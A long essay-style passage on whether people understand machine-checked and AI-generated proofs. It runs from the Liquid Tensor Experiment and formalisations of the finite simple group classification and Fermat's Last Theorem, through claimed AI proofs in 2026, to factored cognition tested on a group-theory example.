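In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the critics of Mochizuki's proof, asked people who work with proof assistants to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved as part of a programme for doing analysis with the tools of algebra. *The Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Corfield 2020) quotes Scholze as saying that it was perhaps the most logically involved statement he had proved. Scholze was 99.9% sure of the theorem. According to Brasca's slides *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, he did not think this was enough, because other people would use the theorem as a black box and might never catch a mistake.

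Johan Commelin, who led the work, worried that other mathematicians would not care. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he could imagine spending two years on it and hearing that everyone already knew the theorem because Scholze had proved it. He therefore asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the project's importance.

In May 2021, Commelin's group finished checking the part Scholze was unsure about, and in July 2022 they finished checking the whole theorem. Scholze wrote in a June 2021 blog post that his proof had turned out to be correct apart from minor slips. He wrote that one thing he had learned was Commelin's discovery that a simple, explicit construction could replace one whose existence depends on advanced topology.

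The other was why his own proof worked, which Scholze admitted he had not understood when he issued the challenge. The group had to formalise some convex geometry, and this made him realise that his proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The region where √|x| + √|y| is at most 1 is not convex, because it contains the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, (½, ½), where the sum is about 1.41. Many standard methods in analysis need convexity, and Scholze's theorem covers spaces that lack it.

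So even someone who discovers a correct proof may not understand why it works. Commelin's simplification is better evidence of understanding than Scholze's report about himself, because Commelin changed part of the proof and it still worked. But the understanding was gained by the people who formalised the proof and by Scholze, who was talking to them. This doesn't show what someone else would learn from the finished code.

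Scholze also wrote that he had struggled to keep all the objects in his head, and that Lean helped by always displaying the current goal. Commelin could work through the hardest part while seeing only one or two steps ahead. This helps a person finish a proof, but someone who sees only that far is in much the same position as Poincaré's readers, who didn't know where the steps were going. People who want to learn the argument can read *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Scholze, 2023), Scholze's lecture notes edited and expanded by Commelin and Patrick Massot.

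### The enormous theorem

A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, since any of its six faces can be on top in any of four positions. They form a *group*, because doing one after another always gives one of the 24, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Finite groups break down into *simple groups*, rather as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families of "Lie type", and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

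The classification of finite simple groups is relatively easy to state. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states it in a few lines of Lean, after defining the groups, and leaves out the proof. The proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that nobody had ever read all of it. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it still had a gap, which was filled in 2004 with another 1,221 pages. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, see the classification as an opportunity to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

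Scientific American (2015) described how the aging mathematicians who understood the proof were trying to save it before they died. Four of them, Michael Aschbacher, Richard Lyons, Stephen Smith and Ronald Solomon, had written a 350-page guide. Younger mathematicians could use the list without knowing why it was complete, much as topologists used Freedman's theorem. If someone found another gap after the experts had died, there might be nobody left to fill it.

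Formalising the whole proof by hand seemed infeasible. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that one part of it, Feit and Thompson's theorem about groups with an odd number of elements, took 15 people six years. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) states that they finished in 2012. In a message from around November 2024, a Lean user called the full job hopeless for humans and proposed it as a standard challenge for AI (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024).

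In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the Enormous Theorem in 24 days. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about four years.

The work exposed many errors in the published papers. Most were minor, such as typos or forgotten assumptions, but Axiom had to make 34 noteworthy departures from the published argument. The largest problem involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which deals with *involutions*, symmetries that undo themselves when repeated, and the other symmetries that commute with them. Huxiu reports that John Walter's 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for PSL₂(49), a simple group with 58,800 elements. The classification still holds in this case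 because the group is already on its list. Axiom's team closed the gap in the proof by proving a new theorem with Lyons and Solomon, using a theory Solomon published in 1976.

Axiom's formal proof removes the worry that the classification might be false, but it does much less about the loss of expertise. Two of the ageing experts helped with the hardest repair, so the project relied on their knowledge at least as much as it replaced it. They and Axiom's team now know where an old argument fails and how to avoid the problem, which is a gain in understanding. There is no evidence yet that more people can explain why there are exactly 26 sporadic groups. It would be better evidence if group theorists who had never worked with the original authors used Axiom's material to shorten part of the proof or adapt it to a related classification.

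### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

A month and a half earlier, Anthropic had published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its AI system Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was already leading a five-year project to formalise a more modern proof. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he reports that he compiled Anthropic's 13.4 million lines and confirmed that the proof is valid. He congratulates the company, but writes that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9% sure of the theorem, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he can tell, the formal proof faithfully follows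 the early literature and adds nothing.

Mathematicians learned more from the classification project, probably because fewer people had read the original arguments closely. Number theorists have studied and rewritten Wiles's proof for three decades, but nobody noticed the error in Walter's argument for forty years.

Buzzard still plans to write an interactive document that lets people explore the modern proof. He promised it to his project's funder and doubts that Anthropic will write one, though the company did give him web pages that are easier to browse than the code. Hearing a proof from its author may not help people understand it either. As a second-year graduate student, Buzzard attended the first of Wiles's three lectures in 1993, found it completely incomprehensible and skipped the other two.

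To find out whether people learn anything from the formal proof, researchers could give one group of number theory students Anthropic's code and web pages, and another group the 1995 exposition the code is based on. Both groups could then work on a related equation, such as aⁿ + bⁿ = 2cⁿ, which mathematicians settled in the 1990s by extending the same method.

### Translating between prose and Lean

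People who want to understand a formalised theorem will mostly read the prose version, so it matters whether the prose matches the formal version. Kontorovich says he would need to read formal statements well enough to be sure they express exactly what he wants.

Small conventions can cause trouble in machine-checked proofs. If someone writes the odd numbers as 2i − 1 and lets i run from 0 to n, the first term is ordinarily −1 and the total is n² − 1. But Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, and Lean sets 0 − 1 equal to 0, so it will accept a proof that the total is n², which most readers would consider false.

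*FormaTheoria*, another AI project working towards the classification, reports a formal version of the Bender–Suzuki theorem that works in both directions (*FormaTheoria*, 2026). This helps guard against mistakes in definitions. A one-way theorem might say that every simple group with a certain property is on a list. If a mistake in the definition meant that no group had the property, the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept it. Trying to prove the converse, that the groups on the list have the property, would expose the mistake.

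A formal proof can differ from the prose proof it is meant to check, even when both prove the same statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on the claim that neither factor is negative. At x = 0, that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think the prose argument was right.

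In their second example, both proofs are correct but use different ideas. The theorem is that the diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix's square never add up to a negative number. A symmetric matrix is a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns swap places. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the prose proof would add the squares of the eigenvalues, 3 and −1, to get 3² + (−1)² = 10. The chatbot's Lean proof adds the squares of the entries, 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. It is shorter, but it would not show a student how eigenvalues help.

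Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. For example, one estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five because it uses a different infinite series. They claim that the Lean code can't be used to confirm the paper's intermediate steps, but not that the paper is wrong.

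They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No program can therefore translate every possible text faithfully. This has little bearing on a particular paper, because its author can explain what an ambiguous sentence means.

Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare selected parts of Anthropic's code with its sources, and a second agent checked each comparison. The agents found no mathematical errors, but several intermediate results are narrower than the published ones or use other definitions. One important step in the proof is showing that certain elliptic curves are *modular*. The 1995 exposition defines this by equivalent geometric conditions, such as the existence of a suitable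 map onto the curve. The Lean definition requires only that two lists of numbers agree at nearly all primes. Connecting the two definitions requires another theorem, which Asher didn't find in the code. The Lean definition is enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but someone who learned only that definition would miss the geometry, much as a student who learned only the logical definition of the derivative would miss that it is a slope.

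### How formal text can help readers

Before formalising a long proof, people often write a *blueprint*, a detailed outline in ordinary mathematical language that shows which results depend on which. The blueprint for Scholze's theorem is longer than the notes it grew out of and easier to connect to the Lean code. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, provides an interactive map with 100 milestones, drawing on 715 papers and books. A newcomer can use it to find where a result enters the proof, which used to require asking an expert or reading a great deal.

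Such maps have to leave out most of the detail to be useful. Han reports that FormaTheoria's work on the Bender–Suzuki theorem alone has 30,298 mathematical statements and 186,187 dependencies, with a longest chain of 458 steps. No one can take in a diagram of that size. Even a good map shows only what each step needs, not why its author chose it. In the proof about triadic primes, for example, a map could show that the contradiction depends on the fact about products of monadic numbers, but not how anyone thought of leaving 3 out of the product.

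Formal proofs can also let readers choose how much detail they see. Massot and Kyle Miller have built a prototype that turns a Lean proof into English prose, with steps that readers can click to expand. An expert could leave "by algebra" closed and a student could open it, whereas a printed paper has to suit both at once. This should help readers who get stuck on a missing step, but it may do less for those who miss the main idea, since Leron's proofs in levels didn't clearly help students.

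Formalising also makes people notice what they fill in without thinking. According to Han, human readers tend to pass over wrong symbols or correct them automatically, and authors expect them to recognise that two definitions are equivalent. FormaTheoria had to state all of this explicitly, and in doing so resolved a conflict between the definitions in two classic sources.

Avigad gives an older example from Euclid. To prove that an exterior angle of a triangle is greater than either of the opposite interior angles, Euclid constructs a copy of one interior angle inside the exterior angle. He justifies every step except the last. Readers see from the diagram that the whole angle is greater than the part. Avigad, Edward Dean and John Mumma worked out formal rules for such steps, building on an observation by Kenneth Manders. The rules use facts such as which side of a line a point is on, and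 never exact lengths or angles. This explains why Euclid's proofs still work when the diagram is badly drawn. It may also be why the professors Weber and Mejía-Ramos interviewed were more willing to trust a graph if the argument would still hold with the graph slightly distorted.

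## Proofs found by AI systems and what people learn from them

Freedman's colleagues learned his proof by questioning him at a picnic table. When an AI system finds a proof, there may be nobody to question. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) point out that mathematicians used to need some grasp of the key ideas to produce an enormously complicated proof. Until 2026, a correct text of such a proof therefore came with at least one person who partly understood it.

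### A conjecture of Erdős

In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, as De Toffoli and Duede recall in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. How much people learn from a refutation, beyond the fact that the conjecture is false, depends on what it contains. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no fifth power is the sum of only four others. In 1966 a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can check this, but it doesn't explain why those numbers work. Other refutations include a method for building counterexamples, which readers can try on other problems.

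Proofs of less famous problems may not attract any readers. In the August essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes a backlog on a website that collects Erdős's problems, where people had submitted dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks many are correct, but no expert had volunteered to check a substantial number of them, and several submitters said they weren't qualified to do it themselves.

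### The Navier–Stokes equations

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how blow-up can happen. If y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², then y = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and has no finite value at t = 1.

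On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) links to a paper and a Lean formalisation, both produced by an internal system. The work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

Two weeks later, mathematicians had learned very little from the 166-page paper. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans". The Lean version is a poor substitute because it departs from the paper's argument in places. But two weeks is a short time compared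 with the three years or so that experts needed to work out the details of Perelman's much shorter papers.

Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) warned on social media that a mainly AI-generated solution could contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. He thought that a solution would make little difference to weather forecasting or engineering, where people already simulate fluids well, and that the problem was valuable mainly for stimulating new mathematics. Something similar may have happened to foliations when students avoided the field because it looked finished.

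Just before OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released related results, also found with a great deal of AI help. They built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa to show that several fluid equations blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao by phone, which Tao (2026) called a "refreshing change" from AI-based communication.

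Tao then summarised the strategy in a short post. The mathematician starts with a flow and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates. That ripple then amplifies a still finer one, and so on. The ripples barely affect the slower flow that drives them. If each stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time.

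Here a conversation conveyed something that an AI-assisted text had not conveyed as well. But Tao had worked on these equations for years, and he passed the strategy on to his readers in one written paragraph. Readers of the original mostly needed a clear statement of the plan, which a written text can provide.

By November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, with Matei Coiculescu, had written a human-readable proof of blowup without an outside force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They also had a new proof for Navier–Stokes without an outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) thought it still needed a proper write-up but found its general strategy clear. A computer constructs an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and the mathematicians then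 prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Similarly, 1.41² = 1.9881 and 1.42² = 2.0164, so an exact square root of 2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42.

Tao listed that day's results in order of how "digested" they were. The Riemann hypothesis came last.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and he bet that most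 of it was unnecessary.

The illustrated guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains the argument through a sum over primes and their powers. For y = 10, the primes and their powers up to 10 are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Each power of a prime p gets the weight log p, so 2, 4 and 8 all get log 2. Multiplying the weight of each number n by 10/n − 1 and adding the results gives 9.114. The formula y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π, where γ is about 0.577, gives 9.092. The difference is 0.023, and dividing it by √10 gives 0.007. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference divided by √y stays between about −0.046 and 0.046, however large y becomes.

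The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a function called zeta lie on a single line, where their real part is ½. A zero with real part 0.6 would add waves to the difference that grow like y^0.6. The proof shows that suitable combinations of these sums stay below a smaller bound, say y^0.55, throughout certain ranges that occur arbitrarily far out. At y = 1,000,000, y^0.6 is about 3,981 and y^0.55 is about 1,995, and the gap keeps widening. The waves would eventually exceed the bound, so no such zero can exist.

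The upper bound is the hard part to prove. The approach is based on Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of certain equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed an auxiliary function that vanishes several times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 12, for example, has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes three times at each solution, there are at most four solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times. The new proof uses a surprisingly long chain of theta lifts as the equivalent, about √x of them, where x is the size of the numbers in the sum. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another.

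Mathematicians began writing expositions almost immediately. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a guide with AI models, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and posted a 164-page version the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling, but reduces the ceiling itself to thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) followed on 2 December with a short derivation that draws on both. Holtz states that she does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs.

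Within two weeks, people could therefore read in ordinary prose why the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, but neither Rubinstein nor Holtz fully explained why the ceiling holds, which is the part of the proof that uses the new idea. A few days after the release, Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years.

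Tao thought it would help that mathematicians could at least talk to a human author. But Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics the proof relies on. Other people have started to explain the proof too. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it. The turnout shows strong demand for an explanation, but it doesn't show how much the audience learned.

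Proofs written by people can also have problems. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and Brian Conrad, another number theorist, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers had found problems in it using AI models.

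### Whether solving problems is the point

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding, and warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Tao signed it (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*), and within a week it had over 7,000 signatures.

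Tao's August essay explains the problem with using solutions as a proxy. In the past, solving a hard problem usually meant that somebody had developed a technique, trained students in it and written it up, so counting solutions roughly measured that work too. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. An AI company that aims only at solutions can get them without developing a technique, training students or writing up the method.

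Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that people learn a great deal from working on a problem, even if they fail. He remembers trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes when he was about eleven. He looked for a cube among the gaps between neighbouring cubes (7, 19, 37, 61 and so on), which are the numbers of small cubes in the shells described earlier. He then took the gaps between those gaps, 12, 18 and 24, and saw that they rise by 6 each time. When he met difference sequences later in his education, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

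He refused to sign because he thinks mathematicians differ in what they want. Some solve problems to understand, while others seek understanding to solve problems, and he didn't want to tell the second group, which includes him, that their temperament is wrong. This is a good objection to ranking one goal above the other for everyone. But it doesn't refute the claim that people learn less from being given an answer than from trying to find one, and his own story supports that claim.

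In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes, as it did with symbolic calculation and computer-assisted proofs. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's proof, and thinks this could usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding. He adds that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that understanding is partly a luxury.

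The work on the Riemann proof supports Nguyen's prediction that communities will interpret machine proofs, since one formed within days. It is less clear that one will form around every result. Torres puts OpenAI's October release at 377 results, and Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that the company spread them over 719 files without properly attributing ideas. In her view, anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Without that explanation, the community has to work this out before it can start interpreting the proof. Nguyen also cites the classification of finite simple groups as a precedent, because no individual can fully absorb it. But its parts had human authors who could explain them, and even so the community came close to losing that knowledge.

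M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response in *Proofs and Prompts*, agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames mathematicians' own institutions. Departments count papers, and he finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Bessis had made much the same complaint about theorems.

De Toffoli and Duede hold the strictest view. They distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. On their view, a genuine proof must satisfy both, so OpenAI's system has given an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution. They cite Jaffe and Quinn's complaint about Thurston as a case of the opposite failure, ideas without enough logic.

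Their distinction is useful, but it makes a poor definition of proof. If a proof must be intelligible, Alpöge's files could later become one, unchanged, because somebody else wrote a good book. It is simpler to say that the theorem is proved and that people don't yet understand the proof. De Toffoli and Duede's worry still applies with this wording, because they also value proofs as something a person can in principle check without trusting anybody, and a person checking 17 million lines has to trust a program.

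### Proofs without a smell

*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, March 2026) had already described what a proof might lack even if it passed every check. Klowden and Tao write that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell" before checking the steps. A good smell comes from a story about how the argument works, including which parts are crucial, which are new and which are routine. Readers use this story to guess whether the method will work elsewhere. The story also makes the proof more robust, because someone who knows the strategy can often repair an error such as a wrong sign.

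Much of what people learn from a proof lies outside its deductions. People who write proofs tend to include motivation, heuristics and hints for reconstructing the argument because they needed these themselves. An AI system trained only for formal correctness has no such reason to include them. Klowden and Tao fear that it will produce "odorless" proofs, which look well written and pass formal checks but give little insight into the subject. They mention AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose verified solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

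The argument is about what a system's training rewards, so it doesn't show that AI proofs must be odourless. The Riemann proof doesn't fit it easily. Its text is about as odourless as a text can be, yet readers soon extracted a recognisable plan from it. The ideas were there, though Alpöge had helped by guiding the search for months and by naming the link to Stepanov's method when he announced the proof.

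In his August essay, Tao finds the grammar and formatting of AI-written mathematics close to flawless, but says that the writing often dwells on trivialities and hurries past, or even obscures, the most interesting steps. It also tends to leave out the overview that would help a reader decide whether to go on. The mathematician Idrissi (2026) similarly complains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that the models explain easy points at length and mention the crucial one only in passing. He cites Tao's essay, so the two reports aren't fully independent, but he is describing his own use of the models.

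Tao also argues that a proof can be too polished. When people write up an argument they found difficult, they usually leave traces of the difficulty, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. He calls this "natural friction" and thinks it passes on tacit knowledge by showing readers where to slow down. An AI system may remove these traces along with the typos and present hard and easy steps in the same tone. As evidence, Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in notes Tao wrote in frustration. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out.

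Friction of this kind could help by marking the hard steps or by making the reader work. Experiments on self-explanation give some support to the second possibility, since students understood proofs better when they supplied reasons themselves. But a reader can also give up, and Tao is an exceptional reader. Telling students about the failed attempts behind a proof, as Leron's format does, did not clearly help them. If the benefit comes from marking the hard steps, an author or an AI system could simply label them.

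Friction also reflects the proof's history. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, argues that an AI-generated theorem may have a legitimate proof but no decipherable history or recognisable personality. Tao argues more practically that authors help others digest a result by describing their insights and false starts, while it is hard to see how AI tools reached an answer, especially when a company keeps the details secret.

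### Better exposition, and asking a model

Tao expects AI exposition to improve considerably, and some of it is already adequate. He reports on First Proof, a project that gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts refereed the answers for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. That result counts the best of four attempts, and a referee's approval doesn't show that anyone learned from the explanation. Still, it is good evidence that AI systems can write readable proofs.

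AI systems may explain familiar material better than new proofs. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* is an interactive introduction that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote and Dunn (2026) published. It explains clearly why a sum over all whole numbers equals a product over primes. The factor for 2 accounts for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and combining it with the factor for 3 gives every number built from 2s and 3s exactly once. Many human authors have explained this before. Whoever first explains a new proof has no such models and must decide which idea is the important one.

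Readers can also question a model, which they can't do with a paper. Thurston valued the chance to interrupt in conversation, and a model with access to the whole formal proof could give thousands of readers that chance at once and answer each at the right level. Klowden and Tao imagine replacing "the proof is left to the reader" with a request to a model, which would supply the missing argument in both prose and checkable code.

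The evidence that this helps is mostly testimony. Idrissi asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics and has found them useful in his research. He also asks two or three other models to criticise promising arguments, then reads the arguments himself, because a model can introduce an extra assumption or apply a theorem where it doesn't hold. Finding these mistakes takes expertise that someone asking for an explanation may lack. A proof assistant can catch a false step in such an answer, but not a misleading account of why the step matters.

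Rubinstein's guide is the most telling example so far. A number theorist working with three companies' AI models turned a proof nobody had read into 265 pages of draft exposition in two days, which would not have been possible in that time without the models. Although the models could consult every line of the formal proof, the draft did not explain the central estimate. The trial in which AI feedback helped calculus learners is more controlled, but those learners wrote their own explanations of standard material. The trial does not show whether a specialist who spends a week questioning a model about the theta lifts could then use the lifts on a different problem.

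## Mathematics tasks as tests of splitting questions into checkable parts

*Factored cognition* is a method of solving a hard question by splitting it into small *subquestions*, which people or models answer separately without seeing the whole. A specialist who questions an AI model about a proof for a week remembers what she learned on earlier days, but factored cognition deliberately does without this kind of memory. Its supporters want each answer to be *checkable*, so that a person can judge it without understanding the whole problem. If the method works for mathematics, correct answers to subquestions could sometimes substitute for an expert's understanding.

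### Fifteen minutes per worker

The name comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation, whose *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, but she can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives immediately. If every copy has 100 copies of her own to help, more than 10,000 people work on the question for about 2,500 hours in total, and none spends more than 15 minutes on it.

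Each worker sees only her own question and the answers to any subquestions she asks. To find 23 × 14, she might ask for 23 × 10 and 23 × 4, then add the replies, 230 and 92, to get 322. The worker who multiplies 23 by 4 doesn't need to know why she was asked. If a question is about something long, such as a book, workers pass on a reference that others can open.

Ought proposed this as a way to supervise AI. Developers often train a system by rewarding results that look good to people, which stops working once people can't judge the results. Ought wanted to record people reasoning in small, explicit steps and train systems to imitate those steps, so that any conclusion would come from steps a person had endorsed. A trained system could then take over the assistants' work in a larger tree of questions. This is central to iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's plan for making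 AI systems more capable while keeping them aligned with what people want.

Isolating the workers serves the same purpose, because someone who leaves after 15 minutes can't build up knowledge or plans that the written record doesn't show. Workers can use any tacit knowledge they bring with them, but they have no time to acquire more, which rules out most of what Freedman's colleagues gained from three days at a picnic table.

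In 2018 Ought said that problems from halfway through a mathematics textbook seemed particularly hard for factored cognition. A reader who gets that far has usually spent weeks solving easier problems and building up concepts and a sense of what to try. Workers with 15 minutes each would have to replace all of that with written questions and answers, and Ought was not sure how they could. One suggestion was to start by writing out the exact meaning of the relevant passages, so that later workers could ask whether one statement implies another.

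### Groups with nine elements

A standard theorem about groups shows where the difficulty lies. A group is *commutative* if the order in which you combine its elements never matters. The rotations of a cube are not commutative, because a quarter-turn left and then a quarter-turn forwards leaves the cube in a different position from the same turns in the opposite order. The theorem is that every group with p² elements is commutative if p is prime, so every group with nine elements (p = 3) is commutative.

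The usual proof uses the group's *centre*, the set of elements that commute with every element of the group. The identity, which changes nothing, always belongs to the centre. A group is commutative exactly when its centre is the whole group. For a group of nine elements, the proof splits into four subquestions.

1. *Does the centre contain anything besides the identity?* Yes. Put x and y in the same class if y = gxg⁻¹ for some element g. The size of each class divides 9, so it is 1, 3 or 9. An element has a class to itself exactly when it is in the centre. The identity does, so no class can contain all nine elements. Every element outside the centre therefore belongs to a class of three, and the centre has 9, 6 or 3 elements.
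2. *What sizes can the centre have?* It has 3 or 9 elements, because the centre is itself a group, and the size of a group inside a larger one divides the larger one's size.
3. *What is the quotient by the centre if the centre has 3 elements?* The quotient treats two elements as the same if they differ only by a factor from the centre. The nine elements then form three batches of three. Every group with three elements is *cyclic*, which means that repeating one element produces all the others.
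4. *What follows if the quotient by the centre is cyclic?* Every element of the original group is then a power of some element a multiplied by an element of the centre. Any two such elements commute. For example, if z and w are in the centre, (az)(a²w) = a³zw = (a²w)(az). The whole group is therefore commutative, so its centre has 9 elements and can't have had 3.

A novice who knows what a group is can check these answers one at a time. Other workers could look up or prove the two general facts about sizes. Combining the answers is also easy, since the centre has 3 or 9 elements and it can't have 3.

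But the centre doesn't appear in the theorem, so a novice has little reason to ask about it. She is more likely to ask what happens when she repeats a single element. This approach works for p = 2. In a group of four elements, either some element produces all the others when repeated, or every element is its own inverse. In the second case, xy = (xy)⁻¹ = y⁻¹x⁻¹ = yx, so the group is commutative.

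For p = 3, the same approach leaves the case where cubing any element gives the identity. This property doesn't guarantee that a group is commutative, because a non-commutative group with 27 elements has it. Workers could answer many subquestions correctly with this approach without getting closer to a proof. An expert asks about the centre because she has seen it help with other groups whose size is a power of a prime.

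Factored cognition could succeed here in three ways. The workers could produce a right answer, which is easy because guessing that the groups are commutative is enough. They could produce a justified answer, one in which people have checked every step and how the steps fit together. Or a worker could become able to solve the next problem, which would show that the written steps had transmitted understanding.

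A suitable next problem is to find the size of the centre of a non-commutative group with 27 elements. Counting classes again shows that the size is a multiple of 3, and it must divide 27, so it is 3, 9 or 27. It can't be 27, because then the group would be commutative. If it were 9, the quotient by the centre would have 3 elements and be cyclic, which would also make the group commutative. The centre therefore has 3 elements. Someone who understood the first proof can work this out in a few minutes, but a worker who only checked that 3 and 9 divide 9 has learned almost nothing that would help.

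The worker at the top of the tree sees all four questions and answers, so she has the best chance of learning the method. But she had to think of the questions, or at least a question that led to them.

### Ramanujan's flashes of insight

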